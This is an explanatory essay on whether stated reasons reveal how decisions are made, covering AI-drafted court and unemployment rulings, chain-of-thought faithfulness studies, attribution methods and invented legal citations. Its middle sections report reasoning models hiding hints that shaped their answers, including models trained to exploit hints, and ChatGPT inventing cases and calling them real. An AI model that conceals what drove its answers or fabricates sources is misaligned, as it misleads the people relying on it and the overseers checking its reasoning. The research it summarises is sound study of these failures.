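A decision-maker who thinks harder may also follow the rules more closely, including bad ones. In *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) note that earlier research on judicial reason-giving concentrated on biases. They designed four pre-registered experiments (with plans recorded in advance) about "hard cases", in which the formal rule and the fair outcome conflict. They also examined how a court's departure from the rule in such a case affects later rulings in easy ones, and whether giving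 reasons changes that effect.

One of the cases in Liu's dissertation has this kind of conflict. A poor man taking his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle had injured someone, and the law required him to pay more compensation than he could easily afford. Judges who wrote their reasons first awarded an average of 183,490 yuan, compared with 138,402 yuan from judges who gave their verdict first. The first group followed the law more closely, but whether they made fewer mistakes depends on whether the law should have taken the man's poverty into account. Requiring written reasons could also hurt Denise, because a loan officer who has to justify each decision in writing may be less willing to make an exception to the bank's twelve-month averaging rule, even though Denise's pay has gone up.

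### Reasons written after the decision

The order matters because someone who has already decided can usually find a respectable argument for the decision. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) reports experiments which found that serving Chinese judges could justify biased decisions by interpreting legal standards and concepts to suit the result, changing which law applied, finding or denying causation and foreseeability, and drawing different conclusions from the same facts.

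The car chase shows how easy this is. A judge who dislikes the corrupt official can write that the danger had passed once the robbers fled, so running them down was excessive. A more sympathetic judge can write that the robbery was still going on while they fled with her money. Neither opinion would mention the bribe. A reader could check every sentence of the first opinion and find nothing wrong, even though the bribe tipped the decision. Liu and Li concluded that a reasoned opinion is a doubtful guarantee of judicial transparency.

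Courts in the Chinese city of Shenzhen now have a tool that makes this kind of writing much quicker. It analyses the facts and legal issues of a case, retrieves precedents and generates the reasoning for a judgment (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2025). In *How do judges use large language models*, Liu and Li (2025) found that Shenzhen judges make an initial decision, have the language model write reasons for it, and then revise the text. This closely resembles the delegation in Liu's third experiment, and Liu and Li argue that it may amplify errors by reinforcing what judges already believe. Their own experiment with judges produced mixed evidence. Liu worries that "it's pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want" (HKU Bulletin, 2025).

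The system is popular with courts because it saves time, and courts in dozens more Chinese cities are due to adopt it. Shenzhen judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, or about three every working day. Zheng (2026) reports that this was 249 more than the year before. The figures come from the Shenzhen court and measure speed, so they don't show whether the judgments got better or worse.

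### Nevada's unemployment appeals

In Nevada, an AI tool recommends decisions on unemployment appeals, and a human then reviews them. People refused unemployment benefits can appeal to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing and issues a written decision. In 2024 the state had more than 10,000 outstanding appeals, about 1,500 of them from the pandemic, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. The employment agency had begun working with Google on the tool the previous year. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) explains that the tool compares the hearing transcript with the law and relevant cases, then recommends a decision, which the referee verifies.

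In its award entry *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation claimed to have cut decision time by up to 75 per cent and "significantly improved" consistency, but it gave no error rate. Yet in March 2026 the agency was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to start using it within weeks, so the 75 per cent figure can hardly describe ordinary use. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* attributes the delay to disappointing accuracy. In tests, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said both problems had been fixed.

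The tool can draft a ruling in five minutes, and the agency expects the referee's review to add 10 to 30 minutes. Without AI, a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours, so the tool may save no time on simple cases. Google's contract requires the tool to produce decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten.

Later in spring 2026, *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent by the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll, described the tool as already in use. Driscoll predicted that review would become a formality, because a referee who kept rejecting drafts would slow a process the agency designed for speed. He also objected that claimants cannot opt out and may never learn that AI drafted their ruling.

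Of the two faults from the tests, a missing document would be harder to catch. A referee can look up a law that the draft cites, but the draft may read well without the missing document. To notice the gap, the referee would have to go back through the file, which is the work that the tool is supposed to save. A mistake about the facts could also be permanent. Experts quoted in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) warn that a Nevada court may be unable to overturn a faulty ruling that a referee has signed, because it cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

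### Can an official delegate the thinking?

Frank Pasquale, an American law professor, argues that in most cases a responsible official has to do the reasoning, however good the draft is. He makes exceptions for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as red-light camera fines and online applications for fishing licences.

Judges have always used clerks, but Pasquale argues that language models are different. A clerk applies legal reasoning to a world that the clerk has experienced, while a language model only predicts the next piece of text. Pasquale also argues that a ruling should reflect real intellectual and emotional engagement with the person it affects. This argument is about what people are owed and would apply even to a model that never made a mistake, so it provides little evidence about how often AI drafts are wrong.

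His other answer is that the law sometimes requires officials to consider a case themselves, even when others help them. In Tickner v Chapman, an Australian case about a development on land that Aboriginal women considered sacred, the judges held that a minister had failed in his duty because he relied on a summary of the submissions instead of reading them. Justice Kiefel wrote that a minister who reads only a summary is considering "someone else's view" of the submissions. Pasquale accepts that no minister can read everything, and mentions a later case with more than 700 pages of submissions, but he thinks officials must consider the core arguments themselves.

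This argument is weaker against Nevada than it first appears, because the referee runs the hearing and listens to the witnesses, and so does not rely on the draft alone. But the tool still takes over much of the work of deciding what follows from the evidence. Legal remedies are also weaker in Nevada, since Pasquale notes that American law lacks a doctrine under which British and Australian courts may be able to strike down a decision if an official relied too heavily on technology.

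The reply to Pasquale is that doing without the tool may be worse. A referee with a long backlog may write hurried reasons, and people with no income wait for them. The agency argues that the tool frees referees to concentrate on witnesses' credibility and difficult points of law. The law professor Adam Samaha, whom Pasquale discusses, has defended some rubber-stamping as a way for overloaded officials to reach decent decisions without using too many resources.

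Suppose that hurried referees working alone get 8 rulings in 100 wrong (an invented figure), and that the tool only just meets its contract, with 10 wrong drafts in 100. If referees catch half of the wrong drafts and spoil none of the good ones, 5 wrong rulings remain and claimants are better off. If they catch only one, 9 remain and claimants would have done better without the tool. The reply holds only if referees catch enough wrong drafts, which the agency could measure by slipping drafts with known mistakes into the queue.

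Liu's results suggest that a minute's thought may work about as well as writing. If so, a referee could record a provisional decision and a sentence or two of reasons before opening the draft, then let the model write the full ruling. That would preserve some of the discipline with little extra work. It would work less well if the referee then asked the model to defend the provisional decision, as Shenzhen judges do.

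### When good reasons become cheap

Well-written reasons have also served as evidence of care. Before language models, an official who had not read the file would have struggled to write a detailed, coherent ruling, so a claimant or a court could take such a ruling as a sign that someone had read the file. Economists call this a costly signal. It is informative because people who lack the quality it is supposed to show find it harder to produce.

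Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and colleagues, in *Does AI Cheapen Talk*, study what happens to such signals when everyone can use AI. In their model, the quality of a job application or business pitch is a sum:

quality = effort + expertise + boost from AI + noise

The reader sees only the total quality of the text and has to estimate expertise from it. The reader's average squared error is (1 − ρ²) × the variance of expertise, where ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the text. If ρ fell from 0.6 to 0.5, for example, the unexplained share of the variance in expertise would rise from 64 to 75 per cent.

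Whether AI lowers the correlation depends on whom it helps more. Suppose an expert's letter would score 8 points without AI and a novice's would score 5. If AI adds 1 point for the expert and 3 for the novice, the letters score 9 and 8, and the reader can barely tell them apart. If it adds 3 for the expert and 1 for the novice, they score 11 and 6, and the difference is clearer than before.

The researchers tested this in 2023 with 343 people who wrote job applications or start-up pitches and 801 evaluators with hiring or investing experience. Each writer produced texts in a field they knew and in one they did not, first without ChatGPT and then with the option of using it to improve the text. Each evaluator read eight texts, knew which writers could use ChatGPT, and estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. This produced 6,440 evaluations.

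When writers used ChatGPT, their texts got slightly higher ratings and were much more alike. Evaluators put the average chance that a writer was an expert at 45 per cent with or without ChatGPT, but they found it harder to tell who the experts were when writers used it. The researchers estimate that screening errors rose by 4 to 9 per cent, based on logarithmic measures and on how uncertain the evaluators were. The plain average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be due to chance. There was also some evidence that evaluators judged writers from countries where English is not the main language more accurately, because ChatGPT helped the experts in that group more than the novices.

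The loss of information in this experiment was modest, partly because evaluators were not very good at spotting experts to begin with. It could be larger for official rulings. A model that has the whole file can produce a detailed ruling whether or not the referee has read it, so careful and careless referees could sign nearly identical texts. A claimant would then have little reason to treat the quality of a ruling as evidence that a person considered the case.

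Evaluators in the experiment responded by looking for evidence that was harder to fake. When writers could use ChatGPT, evaluators were willing to pay about $2 more, on top of roughly $37, for a background check or market research. Similarly, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will still let authors use AI in 2027 but requires a video of an author explaining each submitted paper, because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

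An agency like Nevada's could ask referees to explain a random sample of their rulings aloud, without the draft in front of them. Samaha has reservations about such audits because they cost money and rubber-stamping is hard to define and prove. A referee could also pass by studying the ruling after signing it. Still, if a referee could not explain why a claimant lost, the agency would have good reason to look at the case again.

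## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers had often confused. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually reached its result. A letter to Denise about "concerns about affordability" is plausible even if the refusal was really based on her postcode. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. Because legal consequences follow, they think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

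Nobody can judge whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation looks unconvincing, but the highlighting would never show what the model had used.

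For reasoning traces, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) offers a stricter definition. Whatever in the prompt affects the answer should do so by way of the trace:

prompt → trace → answer

The trace must be enough to determine the answer, changing the trace must change the answer, and the trace must include everything in the prompt that matters. A trace can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a model refuses Denise partly for her debts and partly for her postcode, but its trace mentions only the debts. Changing the debt figure in the trace might reverse the decision, which would show that the trace influences the answer, but the trace would still omit the postcode.

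Hardly any explanation would be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation simplifies the process it describes, so the two will differ somewhere. They recommend measuring how faithful explanations are, and for which models and tasks, instead of declaring a method unfaithful because of one counterexample.

### Changing the input and reading the reasons

The most common test needs no access to the inside of the model. Suppose a bank's language model approves Denise's file. A researcher adds the sentence "The branch manager thinks she is a poor risk" and runs the file again, and this time the model refuses her. The sentence changed the decision, so a faithful trace should mention it. If the trace discusses only her debts, it is unfaithful. If the decision stays the same, the run reveals nothing about faithfulness and the researcher discards it. Over many files:

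disclosure rate = changed answers whose reasons acknowledge the added hint ÷ all answers that the hint changed

The test can reveal only omissions researchers thought to look for. Even if a model's explanations always mention the branch manager, they might still omit postcodes.

Turpin and colleagues popularized this kind of test in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features shifted the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations did not mention them.

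In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the model's written reasoning instead of the question. They cut the reasoning short at different points and asked for an answer. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of mostly school-level science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems. They also inserted mistakes. In one problem, 30 per cent of an imaginary people own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model had correctly worked out that 7.2 per cent of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its reasoning, the model arrived at 6 per cent, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67 per cent, so it was clearly using the written reasoning in that case. On most tasks, larger models depended less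 on their written reasoning, perhaps because they could answer without it.

Many researchers still treat reasoning traces as explanations. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using step-by-step reasoning also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 of 42.

### How often models mention a hint

The models in those early studies wrote a few sentences when asked. Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to write long traces before every answer, but these can also leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two such models multiple-choice questions with six types of hint. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39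 per cent. Models trained to exploit hints for reward disclosed doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Young used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the trace in each of these cases acknowledged relying on the hint, and it classified 69.7 per cent as doing so. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

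In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young also compared the traces with the answers that users see by searching both for words connected with the hint. The table gives results from both papers for the five hints that consisted of added text. The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, influenced too few answers for the first comparison.

| What the hint told the model | Traces that acknowledged relying on it | Cases where the trace mentioned it but the visible answer did not |
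|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 72.2% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% | 38.7% |
| The question's metadata listed this as the answer | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 56.2% |
| This answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 62.7% |

The first column depends heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. When Young searched the traces for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models, the overall rate rose from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. For the professor's opinion, it rose from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent. Many traces evidently mentioned the professor without presenting that opinion as the basis for the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, almost twice its score in the earlier study. Young suggests that it scored higher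 because the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have been updated. A single disclosure rate is therefore weak evidence about any particular model. Even at 74.8 per cent, about one influenced answer in four came with a trace that did not acknowledge the hint.

Denise would be more likely to receive the visible answer than the trace, and the visible answers mentioned the hint much less often. Across all the hints, Young found that about two-thirds of visible answers never mentioned the hint, and in most of those cases the trace had. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in none of 819 answers influenced by it, but in 93 per cent of the traces. A keyword search misses paraphrases, but it would have to miss a great many to account for that difference.

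Asking a model for its reasons afterwards may not recover what is missing. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted reasoning into models' traces, which reliably changed the outputs, and then asked the models to explain those outputs. The models seldom mentioned the inserted reasoning. When it was blatantly unsuitable, the large model Qwen3-235B disclosed it 17.9 per cent of the time, and most others almost never did.

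Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but under 2 per cent of helpful ones. This result is more encouraging for people trying to catch mistakes, because if the pattern were general, the model would mostly omit hints when its answers were correct. However, in Young's own tests, where all the hints were harmful, the same model still failed to mention a quarter of them.

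### Influences that nobody planted

Hint experiments may be a poor guide to ordinary decisions, because loan files don't normally contain answer keys. Arcuschin and colleagues tested a situation closer to Denise's, using loan applications that differed by one sentence about religion. When that sentence reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, the model cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of its responses.

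The researchers had one language model read sample applications and propose attributes that might matter, rather than starting with a list of suspected biases. Software then produced versions of each application with and without each attribute. Two of Google's Gemma models approved applications written in a formal tone 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often, mostly without citing the tone. These effects are small, and most applicants would get the same decision either way, but the few whose decision would change get no warning from the trace. Some of the differences could have other causes, because rewriting an application to change one attribute can accidentally change another. The researchers discarded 42 per cent of the proposed attributes for this reason and accept that some flawed comparisons probably survived.

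Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, often mentioned applicants' demographics in loan decisions but dismissed them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The study counts this as disclosure, but a model could write that and still decide differently because of an applicant's demographics.

### When the model needs the written steps

A model can use a hint like "a professor thinks the answer is A" without writing anything down, but a model that can't do long division in one step has to write out the intermediate steps. This suggests that reasoning traces should be more informative when the model needs them to reach its answer.

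In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR tested the idea with mathematics questions that models could not solve unaided. It supplied clues of varying difficulty. One required solving a brainteaser contained in a pair of emails, then adding 4 to get the answer. When a clue was too complicated for a model to use without writing out its reasoning, the trace almost always showed the steps or mentioned the clue. METR found only three plausible exceptions in 21,272 traces, and those might have been labelling errors.

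METR used a relaxed definition of faithfulness. A trace passed if it contained every major step of working out the clue, even if the model claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream. Models did not reliably admit to using a clue, even when it was complicated. METR also needed an unusual prompt to make models use the clues consistently, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored them. The result therefore supports trusting a trace as a record of difficult reasoning, but not as an honest account of where the model got its information.

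In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) found a similar pattern by altering one step of a correct trace and making the model continue from there. With Gemma 2, a small Google model, only 3.9 per cent of these alterations led to a wrong answer in school mathematics. In 94.5 per cent of cases, the model reached the right answer without remarking on the change. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, 40.9 per cent led to a wrong answer. The researchers altered the two sets in different ways, but when they changed only numbers, the rate was still much higher in hard arithmetic (64.5 per cent) than in school mathematics (3.9 per cent). They tested only three small models, and one trained to reason was better at recovering from the errors.

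Denise's application probably falls at the unhelpful end of this range. A modern model can weigh four facts about a borrower without writing anything down, so it may reach a refusal before it starts the trace. A complicated business loan, with several years of accounts to reconcile, would require the model to write out more of its reasoning. A mistake in the accounts would then be easier to find in the trace than the influence of a sentence about religion.

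### Explanations that help people predict the model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that hint tests depend on models falling for hints, and expect the tests to become useless as models improve. Young's 12 models still switched to the hinted answer between 20 and 45 per cent of the time, on average. Mayne and colleagues propose testing instead whether an explanation of one decision helps an observer predict the next.

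They showed a model a short description of a person, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and collected its answer and explanation. Other models then predicted what it would decide about a similar person, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

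For example, if observers predict 80 per cent of decisions correctly without explanations and 86 per cent with them, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30 per cent. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than those from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

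But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Misleading explanations were not generally associated with differences in sex or race. On the task of predicting income, they were about 1.4 times as common when the second person had a different level of education, but no more common when sex or race differed. These results are compatible with the less reassuring ones from Arcuschin and colleagues. An influence that changes about 4 decisions in 100 barely affects how well observers predict the rest, so an explanation can score well even if it leaves out a factor that would matter in a discrimination case.

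### Why different methods give different reasons

Scoring models don't write traces, so engineers usually explain them with feature attributions. These have a different problem, because there is more than one sensible way to divide responsibility among the inputs.

Suppose Denise's bank uses a slightly more complicated model. Everyone starts with 700 points. A low income costs 60 points. A missed payment and less than two years in the job cost nothing separately, but an applicant with both loses 100 points. Denise has all three problems and scores 540. Here are three ways to calculate how much each problem mattered:

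| Method | Missed payment | Short time in job | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one problem from Denise's file | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Add one problem to a file that has none | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Add the problems in every possible order and average the effects | 50 | 50 | 60 |

All three rows are correct, but income matters least in the first and most in the other two. If a letter gave only the main reason, that reason would depend on the method used. SHAP, one of the most widely used tools, is based on the averaging in the third row. LIME is based on how the score changes near the applicant's own figures, and can give yet another ranking.

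In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues applied four attribution methods to a prediction that a model made about one person's income from 12 inputs. One version of SHAP attributed much of the prediction to the first input, while a method based on counterfactuals picked out the ninth. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 per cent of practitioners said they had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds that practitioners have little evidence for deciding which method to trust, if any, and proposes training models so that the methods agree more.

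A language model can turn attributions into a readable letter, but the letter is no more reliable than the attributions. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a letter that Claude wrote to an applicant in a German credit dataset, giving the length of the loan as the strongest reason for the refusal. The researchers scored the letter as fully faithful because it correctly reported the values, directions and ranking of the SHAP results, but another attribution method might have ranked the factors differently. Language models can also write letters that don't match the attributions, and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that fluent writing can make a baseless reason for a credit decision more persuasive than the correct one.

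### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

Engineers debugging their own model want whichever explanation helps them find the fault. Bordt and colleagues call this a cooperative context and contrast it with an adversarial one, such as a refused loan. The bank knows that Denise may use its explanation to challenge the decision, so it has little incentive to give her a helpful one. Because it can choose among several defensible explanation methods, it can select or shape an explanation that suits it without writing anything false, and she would have no way to tell. The European requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" forbids an invented reason, but it would probably be much harder to enforce against a bank that chooses a convenient explanation from several accurate ones.

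People often trust explanations from a doctor or a colleague because they deal with that person repeatedly and would eventually notice a pattern of bad explanations. Bordt and colleagues point out that this safeguard is missing when someone receives only one explanation of one decision. They conclude that after-the-fact explanations of complex models can't serve their legal purpose in adversarial contexts. If lawmakers are unwilling to leave companies discretion over their explanations, they should require models that people can read directly.

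The argument shows that companies have a motive and an opportunity, but not how often they act on them. It also applies more strongly to some explanations than to others. Bordt and colleagues maintain that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, and the table of points above shows why the question of whether income was the main reason may have no definite answer. But the claim "Without the missed payment you would have scored 640" is either true or false, and anyone who can run the model can test it. Even a readable model would leave the bank some discretion. Denise's original formula fits on one line, but the main reason for refusing her still depended on whether the bank compared her with the average applicant or with people who had only just passed.

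### What an unfaithful reason can still reveal

Stated reasons can be faithful without being checkable, and checkable without being faithful. The table gives a version of Denise's refusal for each combination.

| | Denise can check it | Denise cannot check it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The letter cites a missed payment on 4 March, which did cost her the loan. Her bank statements show that she never missed it. She has the record corrected and gets the loan. | The letter gives her risk of default as 70 per cent and the bank's limit as 25 per cent. The model did refuse her on that basis, but she has no means of testing the 70 per cent. |
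| Unfaithful | A sentence about her religion tipped the decision. The trace blames debts of more than 30 per cent of her income. She divides £550 by £2,000, gets 27.5 per cent, and shows that the stated ground is wrong. The influence of religion stays hidden. | A sentence about her religion tipped the decision. The letter cites "concerns about affordability". She has nothing to test, and finds neither the bad decision nor its cause. |

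Denise can use the stated reason about the 30 per cent limit to catch the wrong output, even though the reason is a false account of how the model produced it. This works because she is checking whether the reason justifies the refusal. If the bank's only ground for refusing her is that her debts are over the limit, and they are under it, the refusal has no support, whatever went on inside the model. For catching this kind of mistake, a precise but unfaithful reason is more useful to her than a faithful one she can't test.

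Her success may not last. If the bank corrects the arithmetic and reruns the file, it will still contain the sentence about religion, and the model may reject her for another respectable reason, such as the missed payment. She would do better if an employee reconsidered the application without the model.

The stated reason may also be accurate even when it isn't the real one. The refused applicant in the example from Arcuschin and colleagues would have found that the debt-to-income ratio was correct and might reasonably have given up. A judge can likewise give respectable legal grounds for a biased decision. Finding a forbidden influence requires either a faithful explanation that mentions it or a comparison between files with and without the forbidden factor.

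Whether a reason can be checked also depends on who is reading it. Denise can't check a 70 per cent risk of default, but an auditor with her file and access to the bank's model could run the model and see whether it gives the same figure.

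## Whether a reader can check the reasons

Denise's bank could send her a faithful, readable explanation that she still can't test. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They think faithfulness matters much less for someone facing a single decision.

### Finding an answer and checking it

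Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. Suppose an AI system reports that a large maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person has to accept the answer, ignore it or solve the maze. If the system also draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. In many other problems too, a proposed solution is quick to check even though finding one may take an enormous search.

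Easy checking makes even a poor adviser useful. Suppose a reader can always tell whether the AI's answer is right, and works the problem out alone when it is wrong. Then:

share of right answers = AI's accuracy + (1 − AI's accuracy) × reader's own accuracy

Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 80 per cent of the time and can check the answers of a system that is right only 10 per cent of the time. If the person accepts the system's correct answers and works out the rest alone, together they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 per cent. If the system were right 90 per cent of the time, they would reach 98 per cent. A person who could not check that system's answers might as well accept them all, and would be right 90 per cent of the time.

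To support their thesis, Fok and Weld reviewed experiments on 29 decision tasks, including lending, bail and medical treatment. By their classification, the explanations allowed verification in five tasks, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair managed this in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also did so when the person saw only the AI's answer and a confidence score. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and "allows verification" is vague enough that the results could have influenced their judgment. One of the 21 tasks where the pair did not do better was a lending task with feature attributions, a kind of explanation that Denise might well receive.

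An attribution, which highlights the words that most influenced an AI system's answer, can fail to help a reader catch a mistake. Suppose a system wrongly labels a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The praise is real, but the reviewer later calls the film terrible, and the highlighting gives the reader no reason to read that far. By contrast, if someone asks where Einstein was born, one highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to check the answer.

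Loan decisions are more like the film review. Nobody can verify today whether Denise would repay £9,000 over the next few years, and Fok and Weld accept that predictions about people always have this limit. But she can check whether the facts are hers, whether the arithmetic is right and whether the bank followed its own rule. These checks can show that the refusal lacks support, but not that it was right.

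### What checking costs

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice about effort. A person can accept the AI's answer, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. Accepting takes no effort but risks a mistake. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only when it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

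The researchers tested this on 731 online workers, who had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people working alone were. When it was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

Highlighting the AI's route reduced over-reliance on mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no detectable difference on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help at any size, because tracing them took about as much work as solving the maze. When the highlighted route changed colour after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version. Paying people 50 cents for each correct answer instead of 1 cent also reduced over-reliance. In the last experiment, people could give up some pay to see an explanation. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 19 more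 for a highlighted route than for written directions.

These results show that people use explanations to catch mistakes when the effort is small and the reward is worth it. But the experiment made mistakes easy to spot, because every wrong answer came with a line through a wall. Real explanations seldom show the mistake so plainly. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that developers have few techniques that make checking much easier than doing the task, and that "maybe we need to build some."

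Denise faces a similar calculation when she opens the bank's letter. Checking is worth her while if:

chance of finding a mistake that the bank will correct × value of the correction > cost of checking

Suppose she puts the chance at one in twenty and the loan is worth £600 to her (both figures are invented). Checking is then worth up to £30 of her time and money. Spending ten minutes on her bank statements would be worthwhile, but hiring a statistician to examine the scoring model would cost far more than £30. A vague letter makes checking take more time or money and makes it less likely to succeed, so she may be reasonable to throw it away.

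### How much each kind of reason leaves to trust

The table lists reasons that Denise's bank could give, starting with the one that asks her to trust the bank least.

| Stated reason | How Denise could check it | What she would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A machine-checked proof that the bank's formula turns her data into 570 points | Run the proof through a checking program | That the data are right and the formula is sensible |
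| A quotation with its source: "Payment due 4 March not received", from her file at a named credit agency | Open the file and compare | That the agency's record is right and the bank has not left out a later entry |
| A fact she knows first-hand: she has been in her job for 20 months | Compare it with her own memory | That the fact counted in the way the bank describes |
| A weighing of factors: her debts outweigh her steady employment | Check the debts and the employment, but not the weights | The bank's judgement |
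| A bare score of 570 | She can't | Everything |

A machine-checked proof is an argument written so precisely that a program can confirm that each step follows from the ones before. The reader doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, or even follow it, but does have to trust the checking program and make sure that the proved statement is the one that matters. Requiring such a proof would catch the language model's false claim that £550 is more than 30 per cent of £2,000. It would not catch the mistake about the other D. Hart's missed payment, because every step of a proof can be valid even when the record it starts from is false.

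A quotation can expose the false record, and anyone with access to the file can repeat the check. A fact that Denise knows first-hand is even easier for her to test, but harder for her to prove. If the bank's record said she started her job a year later than she did, she would see the mistake at once, but a court or an auditor would want payslips.

When an explanation weighs factors against each other, she may confirm that she repays £550 a month and has been in her job for 20 months, but still have no way to test the claim that one outweighs the other. The confirmed facts could make the judgement look better supported than it is.

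### Case names that lead nowhere

Lawyers have to cite the decisions they rely on, so their reasons come with sources. In 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over an injury, filed a brief full of decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions and told the court. Judge Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies, and they handed in text that ChatGPT had also invented. Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*) and fined them $5,000.

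Avianca's lawyers could check the brief by searching for each case it named, without having to prove that a machine had written it or win an argument about aviation law. Each search would find either a decision or nothing. If the brief had only described in general terms what courts tend to hold, the lawyers would have had far less to search for.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, about 90 per cent of them from that year. By 10 October 2026 it was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal AI company. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks notes. A British list by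 the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October.

Charlotin's database records who relied on the invented material, what kind it was and how the court responded, but it has no column for who noticed it. In Mata's case, the other side's lawyers noticed. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, in January 2026, the court issued a warning without establishing whether the brief contained invented material, and Charlotin's automated reference checker then found at least two examples. In *Gharavi v. Google*, the non-existent case had come from Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service, and the court declined to punish the lawyer for relying on it.

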